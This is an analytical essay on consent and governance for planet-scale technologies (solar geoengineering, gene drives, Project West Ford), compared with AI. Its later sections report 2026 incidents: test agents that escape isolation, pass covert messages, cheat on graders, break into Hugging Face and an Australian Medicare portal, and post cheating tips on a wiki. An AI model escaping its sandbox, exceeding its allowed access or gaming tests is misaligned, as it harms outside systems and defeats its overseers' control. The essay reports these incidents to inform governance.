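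*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. An election in which AI was a major issue might therefore be decided by concerns about data centres and lost jobs, and the winner would learn little about whether voters accept the risks of superintelligence.

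### What happens when people deliberate?

Polls record what people think before they have spent much time on a question. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta gave about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States more time to consider AI. The samples were meant to resemble each country's population. Participants filled in a questionnaire, read briefing material with arguments on both sides, discussed it in small online groups and asked experts questions. When they answered the questionnaire again, they were somewhat more positive about AI.

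This suggests that discussion doesn't always make people more fearful. But the participants were discussing how chatbots should behave, such as how humanlike they should be, not whether anyone should build superintelligence. Meta also had an obvious interest in the subject.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that questioned the audience of a public event on extinction before and after it took place. Even before the event, the median audience member put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. The median AI researcher had said 5% in response to a similar question in 2023. Anyone interested could attend, so the audience's answers, before or after the event, can't be taken as the views of the general public. Choosing participants by lottery would reduce this problem, as long as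 most of those invited agreed to come.

### Why a majority in a poll is not consent

The polls are good evidence that the American public has not agreed to let AI companies build superintelligence, since about two-thirds of respondents said "never" or "not yet." But even if later polls showed support, they would not amount to consent.

Consent requires the power to stop something, which a survey does not give its respondents. Most respondents to a Future of Life Institute survey said that nobody should build superhuman AI yet, but no company had to change its plans as a result. Respondents also knew that their answers would decide nothing, so they had little reason to study the question or ask who would be worse off. They judged a short description of a technology, whereas a real decision would involve a particular system with known test results and a named developer.

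The 2,000 people who answer a survey cannot accept or refuse a risk for everyone else, even if their opinions match the population's perfectly. A referendum gets its authority from a country's rules, and nobody has given a polling firm that authority. If 60% of Americans told a pollster next year that they wanted superintelligence, OpenAI could not treat this as permission to build it. Likewise, the 64% who opposed it in 2025 did not authorise anyone to impose a worldwide ban.

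## How have technologies that act on the whole planet been governed?

Governments have already had to decide who may use technologies whose effects cannot be confined to one country. The most studied is solar geoengineering. Nobody has yet used it on a scale that would change the climate, so governments still have time to decide in advance who may do so. Two smaller cases are gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild species, and Project West Ford, an American experiment that put copper needles into orbit in the 1960s.

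### How solar geoengineering would work

The leading proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release a sulphur gas about 20 km up, where it would form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect sunlight. Sulphur particles near the ground fall out within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, they typically last 12 to 18 months (Roberts 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*). High winds there spread them around the world.

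According to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years. Engineers could cool the planet in the same way by adding particles to the stratosphere, but they would have to replenish them every year to sustain the effect.

The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection depends on how much cooling people want and how quickly. Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* describes a plan by Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner to halve the expected growth in the warming effect of greenhouse gases. The plan would start with eight specially designed aircraft and expand to just under 100 within 15 years, flying about 60,000 missions a year. Smith and Wagner estimate that it would cost an average of $2 billion to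 $2.5 billion a year. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considers a much faster programme that would cool the Earth by 1°C by 2050, and estimates its cost at tens of billions of dollars a year. The United States spent $916 billion on defence in 2023, so either programme would be cheap for a large economy. But these estimates cover only direct costs, not compensation for any people the programme harmed.

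The effects would vary from place to place. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) notes that no one can change temperature without also changing rainfall, and that in some regions climate models disagree about whether rainfall would rise or fall. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) reports that monsoon regions would probably get less rain under large-scale use. The particles could also damage the ozone layer, and they would not reduce ocean acidification, which carbon dioxide causes directly.

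Even so, many people might be better off. In *Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification*, Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) find that most countries would gain economically, with low-income countries tending to gain most. They also find that emissions would be higher, which may cause further damage their results do not capture.

If people stopped injecting the particles, those already in the air would fall out within a year or two, and the warming they had been offsetting would return quickly. Researchers call this termination shock. At the current rate of less than 0.25°C per decade, the Earth takes more than 40 years to warm by 1°C. If the particles had been offsetting that much warming, much of it could arrive within a few years of a sudden stop, leaving farmers and wildlife far less time to adapt.

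Termination shock is probably avoidable in ordinary times. Tang and Kemp say someone would have several months to resume injections before rapid warming began. The low cost that makes it easy for one country to start also makes it easier for another to take over. The danger is greater after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, which might leave nobody able to fly the aircraft and so add rapid warming to the first disaster. Tang and Kemp don't think the direct ecological effects alone would be catastrophic, but they conclude that governments would have to manage the programme almost perfectly for decades.

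### The free-driver problem

Every country would like the others to pay for cutting emissions, so the world cuts too little. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Solar geoengineering could have the opposite, a free-driver problem, because a single country can afford to cool the whole planet, and the country that wants the most cooling would set the level for the rest.

Suppose there are three countries. A cold one expects to benefit from warming and wants no cooling, a temperate one wants 0.5°C of cooling, and a hot one wants 2°C. If each can act alone, the world gets 2°C of cooling. The temperate country might inject enough particles for 0.5°C, but the hot country would then add the other 1.5°C. The other two could not remove the particles. They could try to cancel the cooling by releasing strong greenhouse gases, but that would add a second risky intervention.

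In a majority vote, the hot and temperate countries would both support 0.5°C of cooling. Only the hot country would support more, so the result is 0.5°C. If all three must agree, the cold country refuses and there is no cooling.

The free-driver problem differs from the unilateralist's curse because it can arise without any misjudgment, as it does with the hot country in this example. Well-meaning developers can correct one another's errors by sharing evidence, but these three countries could agree on every fact about the climate and still want different temperatures.

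In this example, the unanimity rule prevents cooling only because no country has started. If the hot country had already cooled the planet by 2°C when the three countries adopted the rule, it could veto any reduction. A country that expects negotiations about a veto therefore has a reason to act before the negotiations finish.

### Weitzman's voting rule

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proposed a compromise in a 2015 paper, *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. Countries would vote on the amount of cooling, and any increase would need a supermajority. He argued that too much cooling may do more harm than too little, and showed that in his model the right supermajority produces the best result for the world as a whole.

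The size of the supermajority depends on how much worse it is to overshoot. Let h be the harm to a country from each degree of cooling beyond what it wants, and l the harm from each degree it wants but does not get. If a share s of countries wants more cooling, a small increase helps them by s × l and hurts the others by (1 − s) × h. The increase is worthwhile when

s > h/(h + l)

If overshooting and undershooting are equally harmful, a simple majority is enough. If overshooting is three times as harmful, an increase should need the support of more than 75% of countries.

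The table applies this to a world of many countries whose preferred levels of cooling are spread evenly between 0 and 2°C, and where too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little. A loss of 1 is the harm to a country that gets one degree less cooling than it wants.

| Rule | Cooling | Average loss per country |
|---|---|---|
| Any country may act | 2°C | 3.00 |
| Majority vote | 1°C | 1.00 |
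| 75% supermajority | 0.5°C | 0.75 |
| Unanimity | 0°C | 1.00 |

The supermajority does best, and unanimity does no better than a majority vote. But this result depends on the assumption that too much cooling is worse than too little. If too little were three times as harmful as too much, perhaps because extreme heat was killing large numbers of people, the same formula would let just over a quarter of countries raise the level of cooling.

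Weitzman's rule treats cooling as a single quantity, although two countries that want the same temperature might disagree about rainfall. If each country has one vote, the rule also gives Tuvalu as much say as India. More seriously, a country that can act alone has little reason to accept the result of a vote it loses unless the others can punish it. The rule is best understood as describing what countries should agree to, since it cannot make them comply.

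Climate negotiators work by consensus, which is close to unanimity. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes how the UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without its main decision. The European Union, the Marshall Islands and other countries objected to the draft, which did not mention fossil fuels. Some of the objectors wanted stronger action, so a veto does not always favour those who want to do less.

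### Could one actor really do it alone?

The free-driver problem matters only if a country, or perhaps a billionaire, could cool the planet against everyone else's wishes. The Salata Institute (2024), Harvard University's climate centre, warned that low cost and relative simplicity might let a single country do so. But the institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

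Horton and colleagues had argued in detail for a similar conclusion the year before. They accept that the largest corporations and richest individuals might be able to pay, but the main obstacle is getting the aircraft. Cooling the planet by 1°C by 2050 would take a fleet of roughly a hundred to several hundred aircraft of a kind that does not yet exist. Only a few companies could build these aircraft, and those companies depend too heavily on their governments to defy them. Horton and colleagues count ten states with the necessary industry: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

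A state would also have to withstand pressure from other states. Horton and colleagues imagine India going ahead while the United States and China object. India's large drug industry relies on ingredients from China, its armed forces rely on Russian parts, and both superpowers could attack its computer networks. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could carry out such a programme against strong opposition, and that nobody can know in advance whether either could stop the other.

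A secret programme looks even less plausible. *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* (Smith, Alberola and colleagues, 2026) shows that satellites already monitoring sulphur pollution could detect the plumes soon after release, and that observers could spot the aircraft. Other countries would notice long before the climate changed. Small experiments could stay hidden, but they would have almost no effect at the surface.

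Some researchers think cheaper equipment could allow many more actors to intervene in the climate. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) proposes pumping material up a hose to the stratosphere, and argues that the low cost would create so many possible users that at least one would probably try. Nobody would have to organise the whole project, because one group might build a prototype and another test it. This is the logic of the unilateralist's curse, but the argument depends on a hose that nobody has shown to work at that height.

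In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner explore whether private groups could carry out solar geoengineering with large numbers of small balloons. The amount of sulphur needed makes this difficult. Horton and colleagues estimate that the programme they consider would need at least one million tonnes a year. At 10 kg per balloon, that would take 100 million launches a year, or about 270,000 a day. Governments would notice so many launches, and most could stop those on their own territory.

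More importantly, the conclusion about the two superpowers applies only to a large, fast programme that Horton and colleagues do not consider sensible. A country that wanted 0.2°C of cooling over several decades would need fewer aircraft and might provoke less opposition. A programme over the poles would also be smaller, but Smith told Harvard Magazine in 2024 that only the largest economies could afford even that, partly because it would require new and larger airports.

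The superpowers might also not object strongly to a country that began geoengineering alone, or might disagree with each other. *The Geoengineering Put* argues that a country suffering severe heat could have the means and motive to do it, and that a credible threat to do so might push other countries into a joint programme. If a heatwave killed a million people, Washington or Beijing would find it hard to cut off medical supplies to the country trying to prevent another.

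The fear that a lone billionaire could cool the planet seems exaggerated, at least with known technology. A superpower acting alone is much harder to rule out, and Horton and colleagues warn that a dispute between the United States and China over cooling could add to the risk of war.

### The companies that have started anyway

Make Sunsets, an American startup, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States in 2022. It sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. Luke Iseman, a co-founder, told Noema that nobody had asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change, and that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it".

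Iseman is right that the countries and companies that caused most of the warming never sought the consent of the people it harms. But being harmed by one intervention does not amount to consenting to a second. A farmer who has lost a harvest to drought is entitled to object both to the emissions and to a startup in California altering his rainfall.

Mexico's government responded to the balloon launches by announcing a ban on solar geoengineering in its territory, but a Mexican ban cannot keep out particles that someone releases in Texas. The physical stakes were tiny in this case. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that the company had released 213 balloons by early 2026, and that the non-profit SilverLining considers the quantities too small to have any measurable benefit for the climate.

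Make Sunsets is also small financially. According to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026), the company's own unaudited figures show revenue of $10,328 for November 2026 and $527,318 in cash, enough for about 13 months. The company has shown that a private group can begin geoengineering without permission, but it is far from being able to set the world's temperature.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious prospect. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against the technology, puts the company's total funding at $75 million. As of February 2026, Stardust was developing its own reflective particle, whose composition it had not disclosed, and planning field trials. It would still need aircraft and a government's permission to fly them, so Horton and colleagues' argument applies here too. The concern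 is that a government could buy a finished system from a company that profits from its use, before independent scientists have properly examined it.

Private funding for research on solar radiation modification is growing. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, by POST, the UK Parliament's science office, counts about $340 million in funding worldwide from 2007 to 2025, half of it public. Commercial and philanthropic sources provided more than $60 million in 2025 alone.

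### The rules and their gaps

The closest thing to a global rule on geoengineering is a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty. It invites governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have properly considered the risks. Small studies in controlled settings are exempt. The decision is not legally binding, though people often call it a moratorium, and the United States has never joined the convention.

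Other international law covers the subject only in part. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says that no treaty regulates the deliberate release of particles into the stratosphere for peaceful purposes. A 1977 convention bans changing the environment as a weapon, but it would not cover a country that claimed to be helping everyone. States also have a duty to prevent serious environmental harm to their neighbours, but this mainly requires them to follow certain procedures. A country that blamed its drought on another's aircraft would also have trouble proving the link, because droughts happen naturally too.

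Attempts to fill these gaps have failed so far. Lazard reports that governments have considered two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. Switzerland led both attempts. The second, in 2024, would have set up a group of experts to study the technology. African governments were among those that instead wanted a commitment not to use it.

If Bjordal and colleagues are right, low-income countries, many of them in Africa, would tend to gain the most from cooling. African environment ministers nevertheless called for a non-use agreement in 2023. They may distrust the models, expect rich countries to control the programme, or fear that cooling would become an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Estimating that a country would benefit does not resolve any of these objections, so people should be cautious about claiming consent on the basis of economic models.

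National policies on solar radiation modification vary. Britain opposes deployment but funds research, including five small outdoor experiments. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment in December 2024. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) notes that between 2024 and 2026 many US state legislatures considered bills to ban or restrict the technology.

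### Research or non-use?

In January 2022, the political scientist Frank Biermann and other scholars proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or support it in international bodies. The scholars argued that no existing institution could control the technology fairly, and that research would create companies and experts with an interest in using it.

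The UN Environment Programme took a different view in a May 2026 working paper. Green reports in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* that the paper treated the technology as a last resort and found that current science does not support it as a viable response to climate change. But according to the University of Amsterdam, the paper also presented continued research under global oversight as prudent.

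Six months later, the legal scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues rejected that compromise. They argue that the precautionary principle in international law normally holds back an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. No small test can reveal how the whole climate would respond, so only full deployment could provide that evidence, and it would impose the risks it was meant to measure. They also object that consulting people about how research is run does not give them the power to decide whether it should happen.

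This is a strong argument against expecting certainty from research, but a weaker one against every outdoor experiment, because small tests can answer smaller questions. Roberts mentions that scientists still disagree by a factor of two on basic aerosol physics, and measuring how real particles grow and clump might narrow that range. According to POST, such tests usually release between a kilogram and a ton of material. That is at most a millionth of the yearly amount in Horton and colleagues' programme.

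A ban on research might also leave most governments less able to judge what others are doing. In *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), Trish Lavery of the Centre for Future Generations argues that states without technical expertise may negotiate from a weaker position even if they want to prevent deployment. She suggests independent monitoring of the atmosphere, which would be useful whatever a country thinks of the technology. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) goes further and proposes particles with properties that would help states coordinate a shared programme. Such tools might deter cheating, but they would also bring deployment closer, which supporters of non-use want to avoid.

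### Gene drives

An animal that carries one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes or make them unable to carry the parasite.

A gene drive can spread quickly. Suppose it starts at 1% of the gene copies in a population, always copies itself and does the insects no harm. Only offspring that inherit the ordinary version from both parents stay free of it, so the ordinary version's share is squared in every generation. That share falls from 99% to 98%, then 96%, and is below 1% after nine generations, which for mosquitoes could take less than a year. Real drives would work less well, and mosquitoes can evolve resistance, but a successful drive could spread across borders without anyone's permission.

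In November 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity debated a moratorium on releasing gene drives but agreed on conditions for release instead. They called on governments to allow releases, including experimental ones, only after assessing the risks case by case and putting safeguards in place. Where appropriate, the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected should also be "sought or obtained".

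The word "or" weakens this considerably, since someone can seek consent, fail to get it and still comply with the text. The decision also leaves much to national law. It is still a notable step because, unlike the 2010 decision on geoengineering, it calls for the permission of communities as well as governments.

Target Malaria, a research consortium funded largely by the Gates Foundation, tried to put community consent into practice in Burkina Faso. It spent years explaining its work to villagers. It asked individuals for consent to collect mosquitoes in their homes, but sought the agreement of the whole village for a release, because nobody could opt out of a release individually. In July 2019, it released several thousand genetically modified, sterile male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. These mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive.

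Target Malaria released a second strain in August 2025, again without a gene drive and with national regulators' approval. Campaigners had long opposed the project as a foreign experiment on Africans. Later that month, the country's military government ended all of the project's activities and ordered the destruction of its modified mosquitoes.

People disagree about whether this was a success for consent. A country refused a technology that foreigners had largely paid for, and the refusal took effect. But the government had come to power in a coup, and it overrode both its own regulators and the villages that had agreed. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children, who would suffer much of the harm if the refusal was a mistake. The government was also able to stop the work only because nobody had released a gene drive, since closing a laboratory would not have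 recalled one that was already spreading.

### Project West Ford

In 1959, the US Air Force asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory to test an artificial ring around the Earth, made of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles. The needles would reflect radio signals so that the military could communicate over long distances during a war. They weighed only tens of kilograms in total, and the planners expected them to fall back and burn up within a few years. Horton and colleagues describe the project as a Cold War precedent for geoengineering.

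Astronomers in the United States and abroad feared that the needles would interfere with their observations. The American government promised not to launch any more needles until scientists, including independent and foreign ones, had evaluated the first experiment. The first launch went ahead in October 1961, but the needles failed to disperse. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, ran the headline "U.S.A. Dirties Space".

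At the United Nations in 1962, the Soviet Union proposed that states should in effect be able to veto one another's space experiments. The United States refused. The Soviets then threatened to destroy any new belt by sending needles around the Earth in the opposite direction, but apparently the Americans did not believe them. The Americans launched again in May 1963, and this time the needles spread as planned. A few clumps that failed to separate stayed in orbit for decades.

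The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted a French compromise. States would have to avoid harmful contamination of space and consult any state whose activities an experiment might interfere with, but the consulted state could not veto the experiment. The UN General Assembly adopted the compromise in 1963, and it became part of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. No state has formally invoked the duty to consult.

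West Ford therefore changed the law without giving other countries the power to stop a similar project. Opponents of the needle belt were also lucky, because communications satellites soon made it unnecessary. If the belt had worked better than satellites, the United States could have consulted other countries and still built it.

The superpowers achieved much more when they wanted the same thing. In the same year, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, partly because the public feared radioactive fallout. France and China refused to sign. France moved its tests underground only in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, and China did so in 1980. American technical help made France's move possible, and Horton and colleagues find circumstantial evidence that it helped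 China too. Both countries could give up atmospheric tests and keep developing nuclear weapons. A country that wanted to cool itself during a deadly heatwave would have no equally fast alternative to solar geoengineering, so persuading it to stop would probably be harder.

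## How does software differ from planetary-scale technologies?

To cool the planet, a country would have to fly a fleet of special aircraft for years, and everyone else would see it. Training a leading AI model is similar, since it takes large sites and scarce chips. But the finished model is a file that people can copy cheaply without anyone else noticing. So the lessons of geoengineering apply much better to making AI systems than to using them.

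*When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) borrows in the other direction, drawing lessons for governing solar geoengineering from gene editing, carbon removal and AI. It treats the comparisons "as orientation rather than prediction". That seems right here too, because AI and solar geoengineering are alike in some respects and nearly opposite in others. The table compares stratospheric aerosols with two stages in the life of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

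| | Stratospheric aerosols | Training a frontier model | Using a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | Billions of dollars a year | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more, paid once | Almost nothing to copy, more to run |
| Visibility to others | Satellites can detect the plumes | The site is visible, but its purpose may not be | Often none |
| Copying | Each new actor needs a fleet | Each new actor needs chips and experts | A file transfer |
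| Recall | Particles fall out within a year or two | The developer can stop the run | Easy on the developer's servers, impossible once copies spread |
| Small-scale trials | Tiny effects, but little learned about the climate | Agents in training may reach the internet | More learned, but outsiders may get hurt |
| A country's ability to opt out | None | None | Good for products and markets, poor for attacks |
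| Who holds the capability | About ten states have the industry | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Anyone with the file and enough chips |
| Moment of deployment | The first flights | None | Several, some of them private |

### Training and copying

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. Smith and Wagner's modest aerosol plan would cost about twice that every year, and the payments would have to continue to keep the planet cool, whereas a developer pays for a training run once and keeps the model.

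Both projects depend on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city, so other countries can find them.

An observer learns less from finding a data centre than from finding a plume of sulphur. The same building can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of agents, and it looks the same from outside in each case. An observer would need some record of what the chips had been doing.

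The amount of equipment needed also shrinks over time. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that took 100,000 chips to train this year would take about 1,600 in four years, even if the chips got no better. By contrast, cooling the planet by a degree with aerosols will take about as much sulphur in 2030 as it does now. Someone who monitors only the biggest computing sites will keep seeing the newest models, but will gradually miss the developers who are catching up.

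Copying a finished model is far easier than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Transferring it at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. A developer can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, the transfer takes about nine days, which gives the developer's security staff a decent chance of noticing it. Other governments would probably not detect the transfer at either speed.

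Running a stolen copy of the model is harder than making one. A model of that size needs a server with several advanced chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running hundreds of agents at once takes many such servers. So stealing the model does not give a thief the developer's computing capacity. But a criminal group could afford one server, and outsiders could not tell it apart from the ordinary servers around it.

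The number of people able to use a powerful AI model can jump almost overnight, through a theft or an open-weight release, while the number of states able to fly an aerosol fleet changes over decades. Such a jump makes the unilateralist's curse much worse. If an act's harm is twice the typical error in judgment, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 11% with five well-meaning actors and 68% with 50. The chance would be higher still for a stolen model, because thieves are seldom well-meaning.

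### The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders even if its developer has not released it and never intends to.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It had reduced their safeguards to find out what they were capable of. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a service OpenAI used to store software packages, and reach the internet through it.

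OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, which also wiped the messages. Within days the agents had a new message board. Many of them were stuck on 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and they looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day, agents exploited two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several of its server clusters.

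The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most had already got the correct answers by cheating, but believed that the grading software would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was behind most of the attack, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents were involved.

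The Medicare incident happened earlier but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, failed, and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

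The damage was small by the standards of ordinary crime. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists other recent breaches in Australia, including one in 2022 that exposed the data of about 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank. The Medicare case is important because nobody ordered the attack, and it could happen without anyone in Australia using an OpenAI product. If Australia had banned all the company's products in May, the agent would still have reached the portal in June.

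### Who notices?

The satellites Smith and Alberola describe could spot an aerosol programme soon after it began. Australia, by contrast, did not notice the Medicare break-in. OpenAI documented it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and emailed a warning on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

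The developer may not know either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

In a third case, outsiders found the evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were sharing tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such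 behaviour.

Software leaves traces, and investigators can sometimes reconstruct an incident in far more detail than they could a drought. The logs recorded what the agents wrote to one another and much of their reasoning. But most of those logs belong to the developer, so other countries depend on its willingness to search them and report what it finds. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents to them.

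### Why small tests are less safe with software

A geoengineering experiment that releases a kilogram of sulphur can do little harm, but it also reveals little about how the climate would respond. AI tests are more informative because a developer can give thousands of tasks to the same model it intends to release. But an agent with an internet connection can reach the same systems whether it is part of a test or a product, so only the barriers around it limit the test's effects. Those barriers fail because of ordinary mistakes as well as clever workarounds. OpenAI has described outside evaluations in which somebody had misconfigured the testing environment and its models got onto the public internet.

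A test may even be more dangerous than a release. According to the contents page of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The company had sensibly used weaker guardrails in the test, because if a model refuses to attack anything, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Close monitoring can make such tests safer without making the model refuse. OpenAI says it now uses much more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning.

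### The June 2026 suspension

In June, the American government showed that a state can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems.

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

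Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, while foreign partners had to wait. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back early. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day.

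The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the ability that had worried the government was still available in other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

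People outside the United States had no part in the decisions to release, withdraw or restore Fable 5. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process, and that this order did not follow one. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes an "ad hoc regulatory environment", because the government had not settled its role in evaluating models before release.

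The next suspension could be more selective. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. If companies build these, a government with authority over an AI company could cut off foreigners and keep a model running for its own citizens. A country that cools the planet with aerosols can't limit the benefits this way, because it has to cool its rivals too.

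### What a country can refuse

People and institutions can refuse an AI product. A patient can decline to ask a chatbot for advice, and a school can ban one from its classrooms. A country can also largely keep one out. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Some Italians got around the block by disguising their location, but most people lost ready access.

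The European Union can now do this on a larger scale. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The rules apply to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

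This is a real opt-out from a product, and it may also make models safer elsewhere, because a company that wants to keep about 450 million potential customers might prefer to make one safer model for everyone. But a recall order cannot retrieve copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it would probably not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

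Market restrictions are much less useful against attacks from abroad. Countries run the same software, so they share its flaws. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes a wave of vulnerabilities in October 2026 that security workers called "Black October". According to thezvi's newsletter *The Hackening*, several researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of these flaws, in a language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The newsletter adds that Amazon had seen attackers using the flaw four days before its planned disclosure. A country that had banned GPT-5.6 would still have had the flaw in its websites.

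AI may not have caused every failure that followed. A run of outages in November hit American flights, Microsoft's email and a large bank, but Mother Jones found that only one, on an internal network of the National Security Agency, had a publicly confirmed link to AI. The agency had been installing a fix for a flaw that researchers found with heavy help from AI. Still, the security writer Nicole Perlroth, quoted in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, warns that AI attack tools are reaching minor states and ordinary criminals, and that attackers now often exploit flaws before software makers can fix them.

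Refusing AI could therefore leave a country more exposed, because its hospitals would face attackers who use the best models while its defenders would lack them. This is a serious argument against refusing unilaterally, but it is easy to overstate. When someone with access to a strong model finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, every country can install the fix.

A country can also disconnect its most important systems from the internet, and many already isolate parts of their power grids and armed forces. Isolating a whole economy would be ruinously expensive, and isolated systems still need updates from somewhere. But it is at least possible, whereas no country can isolate itself from changes to the stratosphere.

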